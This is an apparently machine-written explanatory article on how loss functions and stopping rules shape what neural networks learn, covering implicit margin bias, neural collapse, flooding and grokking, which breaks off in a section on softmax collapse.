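# How training objectives and stopping rules shape what neural networks learn to do

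## Objectives, stopping rules and the question they raise

A neural network is a mathematical function that turns an input, such as a photograph or a passage of text, into an output, such as a label or a guess at the next word. It contains many adjustable numbers, called weights, and training adjusts them a little at a time until the outputs are good enough for some purpose. Whoever trains a network has to choose a training objective and a stopping rule. The training objective is the quantity that the adjustments lower or raise, usually a measure of error called a loss. The stopping rule is the condition that ends training, such as reaching an accuracy target, seeing a score stop improving or running out of budget.

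The training objective and the stopping rule interact, because a network's weights usually keep changing after its answers are correct. Its abilities may keep changing too, in which case stopping early could leave some of them unformed.

### How training works

The weights start at random values, so the first outputs are little better than guesses. The training program feeds in a batch of examples, compares the outputs with the correct answers and computes the loss L. For each weight w it then works out the slope ∂L/∂w, which is how fast the loss would change if that weight rose slightly, and moves the weight a short way downhill:

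w ← w − η · ∂L/∂w

In this procedure, called gradient descent, the learning rate η sets how far the weights move. Suppose a network has a single weight w, currently 1, and its loss is (w − 3)². The slope at that point is −4, so with a learning rate of 0.1 the weight moves to 1.4 and the loss falls from 4 to 2.56. Training a real network does the same with millions or billions of weights at once. Most software also adds momentum, which means it keeps a running total of past slopes, in which older slopes count for less, and uses that total to move the weights. Mattson, Cheng and colleagues (2019) write this out as a second equation in *MLPerf Training Benchmark*.

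One such move is a step, and one pass through all the training data is an epoch. ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, has 1.28 million training images, so with batches of about 4,000 images, an epoch takes a little over 300 steps. Mattson and colleagues report that ResNet-50, a common image classifier, takes about 64 epochs, or roughly 20,000 steps, to reach 74.9% accuracy with batches of that size.

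### Loss and accuracy

Accuracy, the share of examples that the network gets right, is often the measure people care about, but gradient descent cannot use it. A tiny change in one weight nearly always leaves every answer unchanged, so the slope of accuracy is zero almost everywhere and doesn't show which way to adjust the weights. Training therefore minimizes a substitute that varies smoothly. Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026) point out in *Don't stop me now* that lowering this substitute does not guarantee a better score on the measure people care about.

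For classification the usual stand-in is cross-entropy loss, the average negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct answer. Over n examples, with pᵢ the probability given to the correct answer on example i, it is

L = −(1/n) Σ ln pᵢ

Suppose two binary classifiers label every example correctly, so both have 100% accuracy. The first gives each correct answer a probability of 0.6, and the second gives it 0.99. Their losses are −ln 0.6, about 0.51, and −ln 0.99, about 0.01. A program that trains on the loss can still reduce the first classifier's loss substantially, while one that uses only accuracy would treat both classifiers as equally finished.

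Accuracy can even improve while the loss gets worse. Imagine a network that answers ten two-way questions, giving the correct answer a probability of 0.7 on eight of them and 0.4 on the other two. Its accuracy is 80% and its loss is about 0.47. After more training, it gives the correct answer a probability of 0.99 on nine questions and 0.001 on the tenth. Its accuracy rises to 90%, but its loss also rises, to about 0.70, because one confident mistake adds more to the loss than several hesitant ones. Apicella and colleagues cite earlier work in which validation loss rose while accuracy held steady or improved, because a small group of examples had extremely large losses.

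Language models use the same formula, where the correct answer is the next token (a word or a fragment of one) and the average is over every position in the text. Pretraining is the first and broadest stage of a language model's training. A model's pretraining loss, also known as log-perplexity, is its cross-entropy loss on held-out text, measured before any later stage.

### Training, validation and test data

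A network with enough weights can simply store its training examples, so a good score on them is weak evidence that it has learned anything more general. Practitioners therefore split their data into three sets. They use the training set to compute the slopes that guide changes to the weights. They hold the validation set out of training and consult it during the work, for instance to decide when to stop or which saved copy of the network (a checkpoint) to keep. They leave the test set untouched until the end, because a score used to decide when to stop is no longer a fair measure. *path_boost* (2026), which covers software for another kind of model with the same problem, warns that the error on a set used this way is optimistic and that the final figure has to come from separate data.

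All three sets normally come from one random split of one collection. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, call such a test set independent and identically distributed, or i.i.d., with the training data. Accuracy on it is in-distribution accuracy. An out-of-distribution test set differs systematically from the training data, for example when photographs come from a different hospital or sentences have a structure absent from training. Success on this kind of test set is out-of-distribution generalisation. A network can do very well on an in-distribution test and fail on an out-of-distribution one, and no amount of in-distribution testing will reveal that failure.

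### Stopping rules in use

**An accuracy threshold** ends training once a score reaches a level set in advance. The clearest example is MLPerf, a benchmark that times how fast computers can train standard networks. *Benchmark Suite Results*, from MLCommons, the consortium that runs MLPerf, lists a target for each task, such as 75.90% accuracy for ResNet-50 on ImageNet. The target can also be a loss, such as a log-perplexity of 5.6 for the language model Llama 3.1 405B. MLPerf still uses this rule for very large models. MLCommons' *MLPerf Training v6.0 Supplemental Discussion* (2026) includes a run by the cloud company CoreWeave in which DeepSeek-V3, a language model with 671 billion weights, reached its target in 2.02 minutes on 8,192 processors. Scientists who use small networks as models of the brain sometimes apply a similar but less formal rule. For *Priority-based transformations of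 stimulus representation in visual working memory*, researchers stopped training after 5,000 iterations because most of their networks by then performed excellently on the training data. They kept the ten networks out of twelve that met a criterion of 99.5% accuracy on new sequences.

**Patience on a validation score** is the usual form of early stopping, which means ending training when a score on held-out data stops improving. The experimenter sets the patience, a number of epochs or iterations, and training ends when the score has gone that long without a new best. The network then goes back to its best checkpoint. This is common where datasets are modest and each run takes little compute. *Neural networks for nonlinear regression with serially correlated disturbances* (2026), a study of cloud cover, uses a patience of 50 iterations on the validation loss and ignores improvements smaller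 than a set tolerance.

Apicella and colleagues note that under this rule the score both ranks the checkpoints and determines how many there are to rank. If the score is accuracy, training ends soon after accuracy levels off, even if the loss is still falling. If the score is the loss, training may continue well past that point, or end before it when a few confident mistakes raise the loss.

**A fixed budget** ends training after a number of steps, epochs or arithmetic operations chosen beforehand. Google's *Determine the number of steps for each training run*, part of a guide for practitioners, calls a job compute-bound when the available training time is the limit, and says that such a job should in principle use all of that time. Large language models are trained on fixed budgets. *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?* (Chai and Xiong, 2026) estimates the computation needed for pretraining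 with the common formula C = 6ND, where C is the number of operations, N is the number of weights and D is the number of tokens the model reads. A model with one billion weights and 20 billion tokens would need about 1.2 × 10²⁰ operations. Once the developer has fixed N and C, the formula gives D, which sets the length of the run.

*Train Smarter, Not Longer* (2026) recounts that early large language models mostly made a single pass over their data, partly because studies at the time warned that repeated text led to memorisation. Training runs now increasingly repeat text, because developers want more of it for larger models and, as Chai and Xiong observe, the stock of public human writing grows more slowly than that demand. If U is the number of distinct tokens and R the number of epochs, the total number of training tokens is D = RU, and the developer has to choose R as well. Later stages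 of training also tend to have a preset length. One such stage is fine-tuning, in which an already trained network is trained further on a smaller, more specific dataset. *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports two epochs of fine-tuning for Olmo 3 and two to three for DeepSeek-R1.

**Training to convergence** means continuing until more steps make no useful difference. It suits jobs with limited data but ample computing power, including much laboratory research on small networks. Google describes the end point as a very low training loss, where more steps might still reduce that loss slightly but would not meaningfully reduce the validation loss. When in doubt, it advises training for longer, saving checkpoints often and choosing the best one afterwards, since the extra training should then never worsen the evaluation score. This protects only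 the score used to choose the checkpoint. If a network gains or loses an ability that the validation score does not measure, the chosen checkpoint may come from before the ability was gained or after it was lost.

A threshold rule fixes the accuracy and lets the length of training vary, sometimes considerably. Mattson and colleagues show that runs with identical settings, apart from the random starting point, need different numbers of epochs to reach the same target. A fixed budget instead sets the length of training, whatever accuracy results. Pretraining of a large language model usually ends without anyone checking whether the model is adequate at a particular task. The networks with the broadest known abilities therefore come from runs that ended for reasons other than reaching adequate accuracy. But those networks also have far more weights and were trained on far more varied data, so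 this evidence alone can't show that the stopping rule is responsible for their broad abilities.

### What counts as a capability

Finding out which abilities a stopping rule prevents requires a way to tell whether a network has a given ability. In *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, Harding and Sharadin (2024) propose, roughly, that a model can do something if it would reliably succeed when it "tried". They argue that any claim that a model has an ability needs a set of queries and a condition for success. For adding two-digit numbers, each query is a pair of numbers, and the model succeeds if it outputs their sum.

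On this approach, a capability is a kind of task that a network can do, as shown by a stated test, on inputs absent from its training data. Any claim that a network has a capability must include the test. For example, a network that trains on half of the 8,100 ordered pairs of positive two-digit numbers and adds the other half correctly has one capability. It may still fail on three-digit numbers, which would take a different test. Success on a hard task also does not reliably mean that a network can do an easier one. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) called the abilities of leading systems "jagged" because systems at the time could answer expert-level science questions but still had trouble counting the objects in a picture.

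A failed test is harder to interpret than a passed one. *The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) separates latent capabilities, which the right prompt or a direct intervention on the network can bring out, from absent ones, which need further training. A network whose training stopped early might fail a test because the capability is latent or because it is absent.

### Underspecification

Even a perfect score may not show what a network has learned. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified when it could return many predictors that do equally well on held-out data from the training distribution. They compare it to a system with more unknowns than independent equations. For example, if x + y = 10, x could equally well be 3 or 8.

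Geirhos and colleagues trained a simple network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, every star was at the top right or bottom left and every moon at the top left or bottom right, so the network could classify them all correctly by either shape or position. A person would go by shape, but the network went by position. An ordinary test set with the same arrangement cannot show which rule a network uses, because both rules give the right answers. A star at the top left can, because the position rule labels it a moon.

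In such a case, the network's design and random starting weights, and perhaps the length of its training, determine which rule it learns, rather than the training data. D'Amour and colleagues conclude that a procedure sensitive only to in-distribution performance will return an arbitrary one of the equally good predictors. Stopping at an accuracy threshold is such a procedure, and it ends training at the first adequate rule the network reaches.

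### The question

What might a network fail to learn if training ends once its task accuracy is adequate? Take one network, one dataset and one objective. Let t be the step at which in-distribution accuracy first reaches the level the developers consider adequate, and let T be a later step of the same run. The question is whether, on a stated test, the network shows a capability at T that it lacks at t. The answer may differ from one capability to another. The network can also have a capability at t and lose it by T.

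Much depends on what "adequate" means. A classifier that stops at 75.9% still gets almost a quarter of its pictures wrong, so it would not be surprising if further training taught it something. Learning is harder to explain after saturation, the point at which the measured score can't rise any further. The network then makes no mistakes that affect the score, so any new capability has to come from something other than correcting such mistakes.

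On one view, stopping training once accuracy is adequate removes the pressure to learn more. Geirhos and colleagues observe that a network trained to tell categories apart learns any feature sufficient for the task, so a network stopped at that point may keep a narrow rule that longer training would have replaced. The best-known evidence is grokking, in which held-out accuracy jumps long after training accuracy has reached its maximum.

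The opposing view is that a network has nothing of value left to learn from data it already handles correctly, and that more steps mostly fit accidents of the particular examples. Early stopping became common as a guard against fitting this noise. Language models can overfit too. *Demystifying Training-Time Augmentation for Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) describes how, after enough passes over the same text, a model shifts from generalising to memorising and its loss on held-out text begins to rise.

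## What a loss function still rewards once every answer is right

The loss function determines whether gradient descent can keep changing a network that already classifies every training example correctly. Some losses become flat at or soon after that point, so training stops by itself. Others, including cross-entropy, always have some slope, so training can continue.

### Losses that go flat and losses that do not

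A linear classifier computes a score w·x from the weights w and the input x, and answers "yes" if the score is positive and "no" if it is negative. Let y be +1 when the correct answer is yes and −1 when it is no. The margin z = y(w·x) is positive when the classifier is right, and its size is how far the score would have to move to change the answer. In a network with one score per class, the margin is the correct class's score minus the highest score among the other classes.

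The perceptron rule, which dates from 1958, changes the weights only after a mistake, as *Efficiency versus Convergence of Boolean Kernels for On-Line Learning Algorithms* (2011) describes. It adds the input x to the weights if the classifier wrongly answered no and subtracts x if it wrongly answered yes. If some linear classifier can get every example right, the updates eventually stop. *Perceptron Mistake Bounds* (2013) gives Novikoff's classic result that the rule makes at most r²/ρ² updates, where r is the length of the longest input and ρ is a margin that some weight vector of length 1 achieves on every example. With r = 1 and ρ = 0.1, the perceptron makes at most 100 updates, however many times it goes through the data.

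The hinge loss, max(0, 1 − z), has a slope of −1 while the margin z is below 1 and a slope of zero above that. Training therefore continues after an answer becomes correct and stops once it is correct by a set amount. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) describes a perceptron of this kind, which also updates on "margin mistakes" and stops after a limited number of them.

The logistic loss, ln(1 + e⁻ᶻ), is cross-entropy for two classes. The size of its slope, 1/(1 + eᶻ), equals the probability that the classifier still gives to the wrong answer. That probability never reaches zero, but a computer can eventually round it to zero, an effect called softmax collapse.

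| Margin z | Perceptron slope | Hinge slope | Logistic slope | Logistic loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 1 | 1 | 0.73 | 1.31 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 0.38 | 0.47 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0.12 | 0.13 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 0.007 | 0.007 |

(The table gives the slopes without their minus signs.)

A linear classifier that gets every training example right can always lower its logistic loss by making its weights larger. Doubling every weight doubles every margin, which makes the classifier more confident but changes none of its answers. Further training also changes the direction of the weights, which does determine the answers, so the classifier can still learn after it reaches zero training error.

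### The maximum-margin theorem

Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, worked out where that direction ends up. They considered data that a linear classifier can separate perfectly, a loss with an exponential tail such as the logistic loss, and gradient descent with a small enough fixed learning rate. After t steps the weights are

w(t) = ŵ log t + ρ(t)

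Here ŵ is the shortest weight vector that gives every example a margin of at least 1. Its direction defines the maximum-margin separator, the boundary farthest from its nearest examples. The remainder ρ(t) stays bounded for almost every dataset, so the first term eventually dominates. This result holds from any starting point, even though the loss has no explicit margin term.

One illustration uses four points, with (0.5, 1.5) and (1.5, 0.5) labelled yes and (−0.5, −1.5) and (−1.5, −0.5) labelled no. A perceptron that starts with zero weights and is trained on (0.5, 1.5) first makes one update, to w = (0.5, 1.5), then stops because it classifies all four points correctly. Starting with (1.5, 0.5) would have led it to stop at w = (1.5, 0.5) instead. With the weights rescaled to length 1, the smallest margin is about 0.95 in both cases. The diagonal between these two directions gives the largest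 possible value, about 1.41.

Gradient descent on the logistic loss would continue from where the perceptron stopped. At w = (0.5, 1.5), the first point has a margin of 2.5 and the second a margin of 1.5, so their slopes are about 0.08 and 0.18. The second point has more than twice as much influence on the next step, which turns the weights towards the diagonal. As the weights grow, this imbalance becomes extreme, because each example's influence shrinks exponentially with its margin. Eventually only the examples nearest the boundary, called support vectors, affect the direction.

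The same exponential makes the process very slow. For a single weight w with a slope of about e⁻ʷ and a learning rate of 1, going from 5 to 6 takes roughly 250 steps, and going from 10 to 11 takes roughly 38,000. The weight therefore grows like log t, while the loss falls like 1/t. Since ρ(t) stays about the same size while the main term grows like log t, the error in the direction shrinks only like 1/log t. Halving that error requires squaring the number of steps, for example from a thousand to a million. Over the same stretch the loss falls a thousandfold, so it is close to zero long before the direction is nearly right.

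The choice of loss and algorithm can change how fast training converges or which separator it reaches. Nacson, Lee and Gunasekar (2018), in *Convergence of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, showed that losses with heavier tails do not lead to the maximum-margin separator. They also showed that, with the exponential loss, increasing the step size to compensate for the vanishing slope improves the rate from 1/log t to log t/√t. *Transformers Efficiently Perform In-Context Logistic Regression via Normalized Gradient Descent* (2026) lists later results, including that momentum does not change which separator training reaches. Adam, which adapts the step size for each weight, instead favours a margin that depends on the largest single weight rather than on the overall length of the weight vector.

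If training with the logistic loss stops at zero training error, it keeps the first separator it reaches, as the perceptron rule does by design. That separator depends on the starting weights. Whether stopping there reduces accuracy depends on whether a wider margin helps with new examples. *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms* (2022), a survey, cites standard bounds on test error that improve as the margin grows. These bounds are a reason to expect a wider margin to help, but they don't guarantee it for a particular dataset.

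### Rising validation loss

Growing weights also make the model more confident in any remaining mistakes, which can raise the validation loss even while accuracy improves. For example, if the maximum-margin separator gives a validation example a margin of −1, the loss on it is 1.31, and doubling the weights raises that loss to 2.13. Soudry and colleagues proved that a single such example makes the validation loss grow at least as fast as log t.

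The same pattern appeared in a convolutional network (a standard type of image classifier) trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes.

| Epoch | Training error | Validation error | Validation loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 4% | 12.4% | 0.52 |
| 100 | 1.2% | 10.4% | 0.55 |
| 400 | 0.07% | 9.1% | 0.77 |
| 2,000 | 0% | 8.92% | 1.01 |
| 4,000 | 0% | 8.9% | 1.18 |

Choosing among these checkpoints by validation loss would select epoch 50, which has the highest error rate. Soudry and colleagues therefore advise using the validation error rate to decide when to stop training, rather than the validation loss or a levelling-off of the training loss. In their table, most of the improvement came while the network was still making mistakes on the training data, and the last 2,000 epochs reduced the validation error by only 0.02 percentage points.

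### What is proved for deep networks

The theorem covers linear classifiers. It also applies to the last layer of a deep network if the earlier layers have stopped changing and their output is linearly separable. Nacson and colleagues extended it to linear networks of any depth, which lack the nonlinear functions that ordinary networks have between layers.

The first results for nonlinear networks assumed that the network was homogeneous, meaning that multiplying all its weights by a factor a multiplies its output by aᴹ for some fixed M. *The Implicit Bias of Adam and Muon on Smooth Homogeneous Neural Networks* (2026) summarises what Lyu and Li, and then Ji and Telgarsky, proved about these networks. The direction of the weights converges to one that satisfies the first-order conditions for a maximum margin. This is weaker than the linear result, because many directions in a nonlinear network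 can satisfy those conditions without having the largest possible margin. The same paper cites work that found Adam to be biased towards the ordinary margin on homogeneous networks, unlike on linear classifiers.

Many practical networks are not homogeneous, often because they contain residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output. In *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Non-Homogeneous Deep Networks*, Cai, Zhou and colleagues (2025) extended the results to nearly homogeneous networks, including VGG, an older type of image classifier, and ResNet without its normalisation layers. They proved that once the training loss is below a threshold, the margin (divided by the size of the weights raised to the power M) rises almost steadily and the direction converges. For an exactly homogeneous network with n examples, the threshold is an average exponential loss of 1/n. Any network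 below it classifies all n examples correctly, so the guaranteed growth in margin happens only after the training error reaches zero.

Cai and colleagues analysed two-class problems with the exponential loss and gradient descent on the whole dataset at once. Their proof does not cover normalisation layers or softmax attention, which transformers, the usual design for language models, use to weight earlier tokens. *Gaussian Match-and-Copy* (2026) covers attention, but only in a minimal model that finds a match earlier in a sequence and copies from it. Under some technical assumptions, the model's weights grow like log t towards a maximum-margin solution, and its attention concentrates on the correct match.

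Beyond these cases, the evidence is experimental. *Position* (2026), an essay on research methods, cites Lyu and Li, who measured margins that kept growing in small networks trained on CIFAR and on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. No one has yet proved that a full-size language model moves towards a maximum-margin solution. Such a model also rarely reaches zero training error, because the same words can continue in many ways.

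### Neural collapse

Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020) made the most extensive measurements of what happens after training error reaches zero, in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*. They trained VGG, ResNet and DenseNet image classifiers on seven datasets: MNIST, FashionMNIST, SVHN, CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, STL-10 and ImageNet. Each run lasted 300 or 350 epochs. They counted training error as zero once training accuracy reached 99.9% (99.6% for ImageNet), because some of the datasets contain wrong labels.

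They looked at the features, the list of numbers that a network computes just before its final scores. As training continued past zero error, four things happened together, and they named the combination neural collapse:

- The features of all training images in a class drew together around the class average.
- The class averages moved to equal distances from their common centre, with equal and maximal angles between them. The cosine of each angle approached −1/(C − 1) for C classes, which means 120° for three classes and about 96° for ten.
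- The final layer's weights for each class lined up with that class's average.
- The network's answer became the class whose average was nearest.

Stopping at zero training error would have left this rearrangement unfinished, but training further had only a small effect on test accuracy. Accuracy rose between the first zero-error epoch and the last in 18 of 21 combinations of dataset and network, with a median change of 0.35 percentage points. More than half of the total gain came from STL-10, where DenseNet rose from 67.79% to 70.81%. On ImageNet, the largest dataset, VGG improved from 47.26% to 50.12%, but ResNet fell from 65.41% to 64.45% and DenseNet from 65.04% to 62.38%. Papyan and colleagues chose each learning rate by test error at the last epoch, which biases the comparison in that epoch's favour.

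Robustness also improved. For 100 test images per combination, Papyan and colleagues computed the smallest change to the image that would alter the network's answer, as a fraction of the image's size. This fraction rose by a median of 0.025 and a mean of 0.245 after zero error, so a few combinations account for most of the average gain. They report that most of the improvement in robustness came after zero error. An accuracy threshold would have missed this gain, since accuracy on unaltered images barely changed.

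It is doubtful that neural collapse causes these gains. *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* (2022) reports that the features of test images do not collapse in the same way as those of training images, and that in several settings more collapse on the training set coincided with worse test accuracy or worse transfer to other tasks.

Súkeník, Lampert and Mondelli (2025) proved in *Neural Collapse is Globally Optimal in Deep Regularized ResNets and Transformers* that, in very deep networks trained with weight decay (a steady pull of the weights towards zero), the lowest-loss solutions approximate the collapsed arrangement, and do so more closely as depth increases. They did not prove that gradient descent finds these solutions, although collapse did increase with depth in their experiments. The proof also applies only when each input has one correct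 label, so they do not expect collapse in language pretraining, where one context can have many continuations.

### Whether the loss has to reach zero

Noisy labels are a strong reason not to train indefinitely. In *Benefits of Early Stopping in Gradient Descent for Overparameterized Logistic Regression*, Wu, Bartlett and colleagues (2025) studied linear classifiers with at least as many weights as examples, on data whose labels are partly determined by chance. Such a classifier can fit every training label, including the noisy ones. They proved that with a well-chosen stopping time, the classifier's predicted probabilities approach the true ones as the amount of data grows, while training forever drives its expected loss on new data to infinity.

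Accuracy can suffer too. For one class of these problems, any classifier that reaches zero training error on n examples has an excess error of at least about 1/√(ln n). Halving that bound requires increasing the number of examples from n to n⁴, for example from a thousand to a trillion. The early-stopped classifier needs far fewer examples, but Wu and colleagues note that it is not a practical algorithm, because choosing their stopping time requires knowing the true weights.

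Training image networks further after they have fitted noisy labels may make little difference to their error on new pictures. *When is early stopping beneficial under label noise?* (2026) describes five types of network trained to tell cats from dogs, using 4,916 correctly labelled pictures and 1,228 pictures of cars with random labels. After the networks had memorised the car labels, their error on new pictures of cats and dogs stayed roughly level while the training loss continued to fall.

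Ishida, Yamane and colleagues (2020), in *Do We Need Zero Training Loss After Achieving Zero Training Error?*, tested a way to continue training without letting the loss approach zero. Their method, flooding, replaces the loss J with

|J − b| + b

where b is a small positive number called the flood level. Above b, this is the ordinary loss. Below b, the slope changes sign, so the next step raises the loss again. With b = 0.05, for example, a loss of 0.03 becomes 0.07. The training loss then hovers around b while the weights keep moving. A network can still get every training example right at this level, since giving each correct answer a probability of 0.95 produces a loss of about 0.05.

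They trained for 500 epochs and chose b by validation accuracy. In the table, "early stopping" means keeping the checkpoint with the best validation accuracy.

| Test accuracy | Ordinary loss, last epoch | Ordinary loss, early stopping | Flooding, last epoch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two overlapping groups of points, 10% of labels flipped | 78.44% | 81.09% | 83.59% |
| Kuzushiji-MNIST (handwritten Japanese), basic network | 92.27% | 92.24% | 93.15% |
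| CIFAR-10, basic set-up | 75.38% | 74.98% | 75.31% |
| CIFAR-10, varied images and falling learning rate | 88.05% | 88.06% | 89.61% |
| CIFAR-100, basic set-up | 46.00% | 46.87% | 45.83% |

Flooding helped most on small artificial datasets with many wrong labels. On standard image datasets its gains were mostly below one percentage point, and in the basic CIFAR set-ups it did slightly worse than ordinary training. The best flood level often left training accuracy at 100%. Because the flood level applies to the average loss of a batch, some examples can still have a loss near zero while others stay well above it. Later versions apply a flood level to each example separately. *Class-wise Flooding Regularization for Imbalanced Image Classification* (2025) describes one called iFlood, and *AdaFlood* (Bae, Ahmed and colleagues, 2023) adjusts the level to each example's difficulty.

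Flooding keeps the training loss near a set floor while training continues, which helps separate the effect of a lower loss from the effect of more steps. In the stronger CIFAR-10 set-up, continuing at the floor gave about 1.5 percentage points more accuracy than either early stopping or driving the loss towards zero, so the extra steps helped even though the loss had stopped falling. Ishida and colleagues suggest that the weights drift into flatter regions, where small changes to them barely affect the loss. In their plots, the test loss becomes lower and flatter during flooding, which fits this explanation but does not establish that flatness caused the improvement.

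## Generalisation that arrives long after memorisation

The image classifiers that Papyan and colleagues trained past zero error already did reasonably well on new pictures, so further training could improve them only a little. Grokking can bring a much larger gain. On some small arithmetic tasks, a network goes from chance accuracy on new questions to getting nearly all of them right. Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) first reported and named this delayed jump in *Grokking*.

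### The original experiments

Power and colleagues trained networks to fill in the blanks in tables of mathematical operations. Many of the tables used modular arithmetic, in which numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock. In arithmetic modulo 97, the count returns to 0 after 96, so 90 + 20 is 13. Each number appeared as an arbitrary symbol, so nothing in the input indicated that 12 comes after 11. The network was a two-layer transformer with about 400,000 weights. They trained it on a random share of each table and used the rest for validation.

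The best-known run trained a network on half of the 9,312 equations for division modulo 97. Training accuracy was nearly perfect in under 1,000 steps. Validation accuracy hardly moved until about step 100,000 and took close to a million steps to become nearly perfect. Validation loss rose from about step 100 to about step 100,000 before it fell. Power and colleagues left out weight decay in this run to emphasise how late generalisation can begin.

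The delay depended heavily on the amount of training data. On a table of permutations of five objects, when 25–30% of the table was used for training, each percentage point of data removed added 40–50% to the median time to generalise. At that rate, removing five points would make that time about six times as long. The time needed to fit the training set stayed between 1,000 and 10,000 steps. With much more data, training and validation accuracy rose almost together. On one operation, x³ + xy² + y modulo 97, the network did not generalise within 100,000 steps, even when trained on 95% of the table.

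### What the network learns

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out what one such network computes. They trained a one-layer transformer to add modulo 113, using 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs and strong weight decay. It soon got every training pair right, and after about 10,000 epochs it got nearly all the others right too. By then it was doing addition by rotation:

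1. The first layer turns the number a into a point on a circle, at the angle wa, and does the same for b. Here w = 2πk/113, and the whole number k is called the frequency.
2. The middle layers combine the two points into one at the angle w(a + b), using identities such as cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb).
3. The last layer gives each possible answer c a score of cos(w(a + b − c)), which is highest when c is the correct sum.

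The network did this at five frequencies (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52) and added up the scores. With only one frequency, some wrong answers would score almost as high as the right one. At frequency 14, an answer that is off by 8 scores 0.998, against 1 for the correct answer. At frequency 35 the same wrong answer scores −0.99, so the sum separates them clearly.

Nanda and colleagues found that a sum of these cosines accounted for 95% of the variation in the network's scores. Deleting any of the five frequencies made the loss much worse, while deleting everything else reduced the loss by 70%. Networks trained with other settings can learn a different method. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) describes later work that found a second circuit for the same task, nicknamed the "pizza" in contrast to this "clock".

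Knowing the five frequencies made it possible to look for them earlier in training. Nanda and colleagues measured the loss with only these frequencies kept, and the training loss with only these frequencies removed. The run had three phases:

| Phase | Epochs | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | 0–1,400 | Training loss fell, but the network made no use of the five frequencies |
| Circuit formation | 1,400–9,400 | Correct training answers came to depend on the five frequencies, while test loss stayed high |
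| Clean-up | 9,400–14,000 | Weight decay removed the leftover memorisation, and test loss suddenly dropped |

The jump in test accuracy therefore came at the end of a long, gradual change. A copy of the network saved at epoch 1,400 would have had almost none of the rotation method, while one saved at epoch 9,000 would have had most of it but still failed the test because the memorised component dominated its output.

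### Circuit efficiency

Nanda and colleagues' networks did not grok without weight decay or some other form of regularisation, meaning a technique that discourages overfitting. Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, built a general explanation on weight decay. They treat the total loss as

L = cross-entropy + (α/2)‖θ‖²

where ‖θ‖ is the overall size of the weights and α is the strength of the decay. Higher scores for the correct answers reduce the first term but require larger weights, which increase the second. A circuit, meaning a mechanism inside the network, is efficient if it produces high scores with small weights.

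Suppose memorising needs weights of size 40 to produce a certain score, while a general rule needs only 30. The penalties are 800α and 450α, so gradient descent can reduce the total loss by replacing memorisation with the rule, even though no training answer changes. For grokking to occur, the rule must also be slower to learn. In a simplified simulation, Varma and colleagues made the rule as fast to learn as memorisation, and the delay before generalisation disappeared. When they made the rule need larger weights than memorisation for the same score, the test loss never fell.

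This explanation implies that a general rule is more efficient than memorising only above a critical dataset size. Each extra example makes memorising less efficient, but the rule covers new examples with no loss of efficiency.

Varma and colleagues used this to predict that generalisation could be undone. They trained networks on the full table for addition modulo 113 until they generalised perfectly, then continued training them on a small part of it. When that part was below the critical size, test accuracy fell to nearly zero, which they called ungrokking. This differs from anti-grokking, in which test accuracy collapses while the data stay the same. The size at which accuracy fell did not depend on the strength of weight decay, as they had also predicted. They expected that some networks trained near the critical size might end up with a mixture of the two circuits, and at least 6 of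 200 runs with 1,500 to 2,050 examples settled at middling test accuracy.

The successful predictions are good evidence for this explanation when training uses weight decay. The explanation doesn't cover Power and colleagues' million-step run, which used no weight decay. Varma and colleagues call their explanation incomplete for this reason and suggest that gradient descent may itself favour efficient circuits, just as it favours wide margins.

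### From lazy to rich learning

Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics*, produced grokking without weight decay in a two-layer network, and its weights grew throughout. They explain the delay by a change in how the network learns. If the weights w stay close to their random starting values w₀, the output is approximately

f(w, x) ≈ f(w₀, x) + ∇f(w₀, x) · (w − w₀)

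In this "lazy" regime, the network behaves like a linear model on fixed, random features, and training changes only how much weight each feature gets. Adjusting these weights can be enough to fit the training data. If the random features are poorly suited to the task, the network generalises only once training enters the "rich" regime, in which the features themselves change.

This explanation requires an intermediate amount of data. In one task, the target is a quadratic function of D inputs. A lazy network needs on the order of D² examples to learn it, while a network that learns features needs on the order of D. With 100 inputs and between roughly 100 and 10,000 examples, only a network that learns features can generalise.

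Kumar and colleagues controlled laziness by multiplying the network's output by a constant. With a large constant, tiny changes in the weights can fit the data, so the features barely change. Reducing the constant shortened the delay until it vanished, both on handwritten digits and in Nanda and colleagues' transformer. On the quadratic task, the less lazy networks also ended with a lower test loss.

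The two explanations are compatible. *A Theoretical Framework for Grokking* (2025) analyses training as a fast approach to the lazy solution followed by a slow drift towards the rich one, which weight decay can trigger or speed up. *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* (2025) notes that the size of the weights often changes along with generalisation, but that the causal link is unclear.

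### Softmax collapse

Without weight decay, networks trained on cross-entropy often never generalise. Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues (2025), in *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability*, traced this failure to rounding. A classifier's raw scores are called logits, and the softmax function turns them into probabilities by raising e to each logit and dividing by the sum of these powers over all answers. Prieto and colleagues found that once every training answer was right, the updates soon mostly made all the logits larger, which doesn't change any answers.

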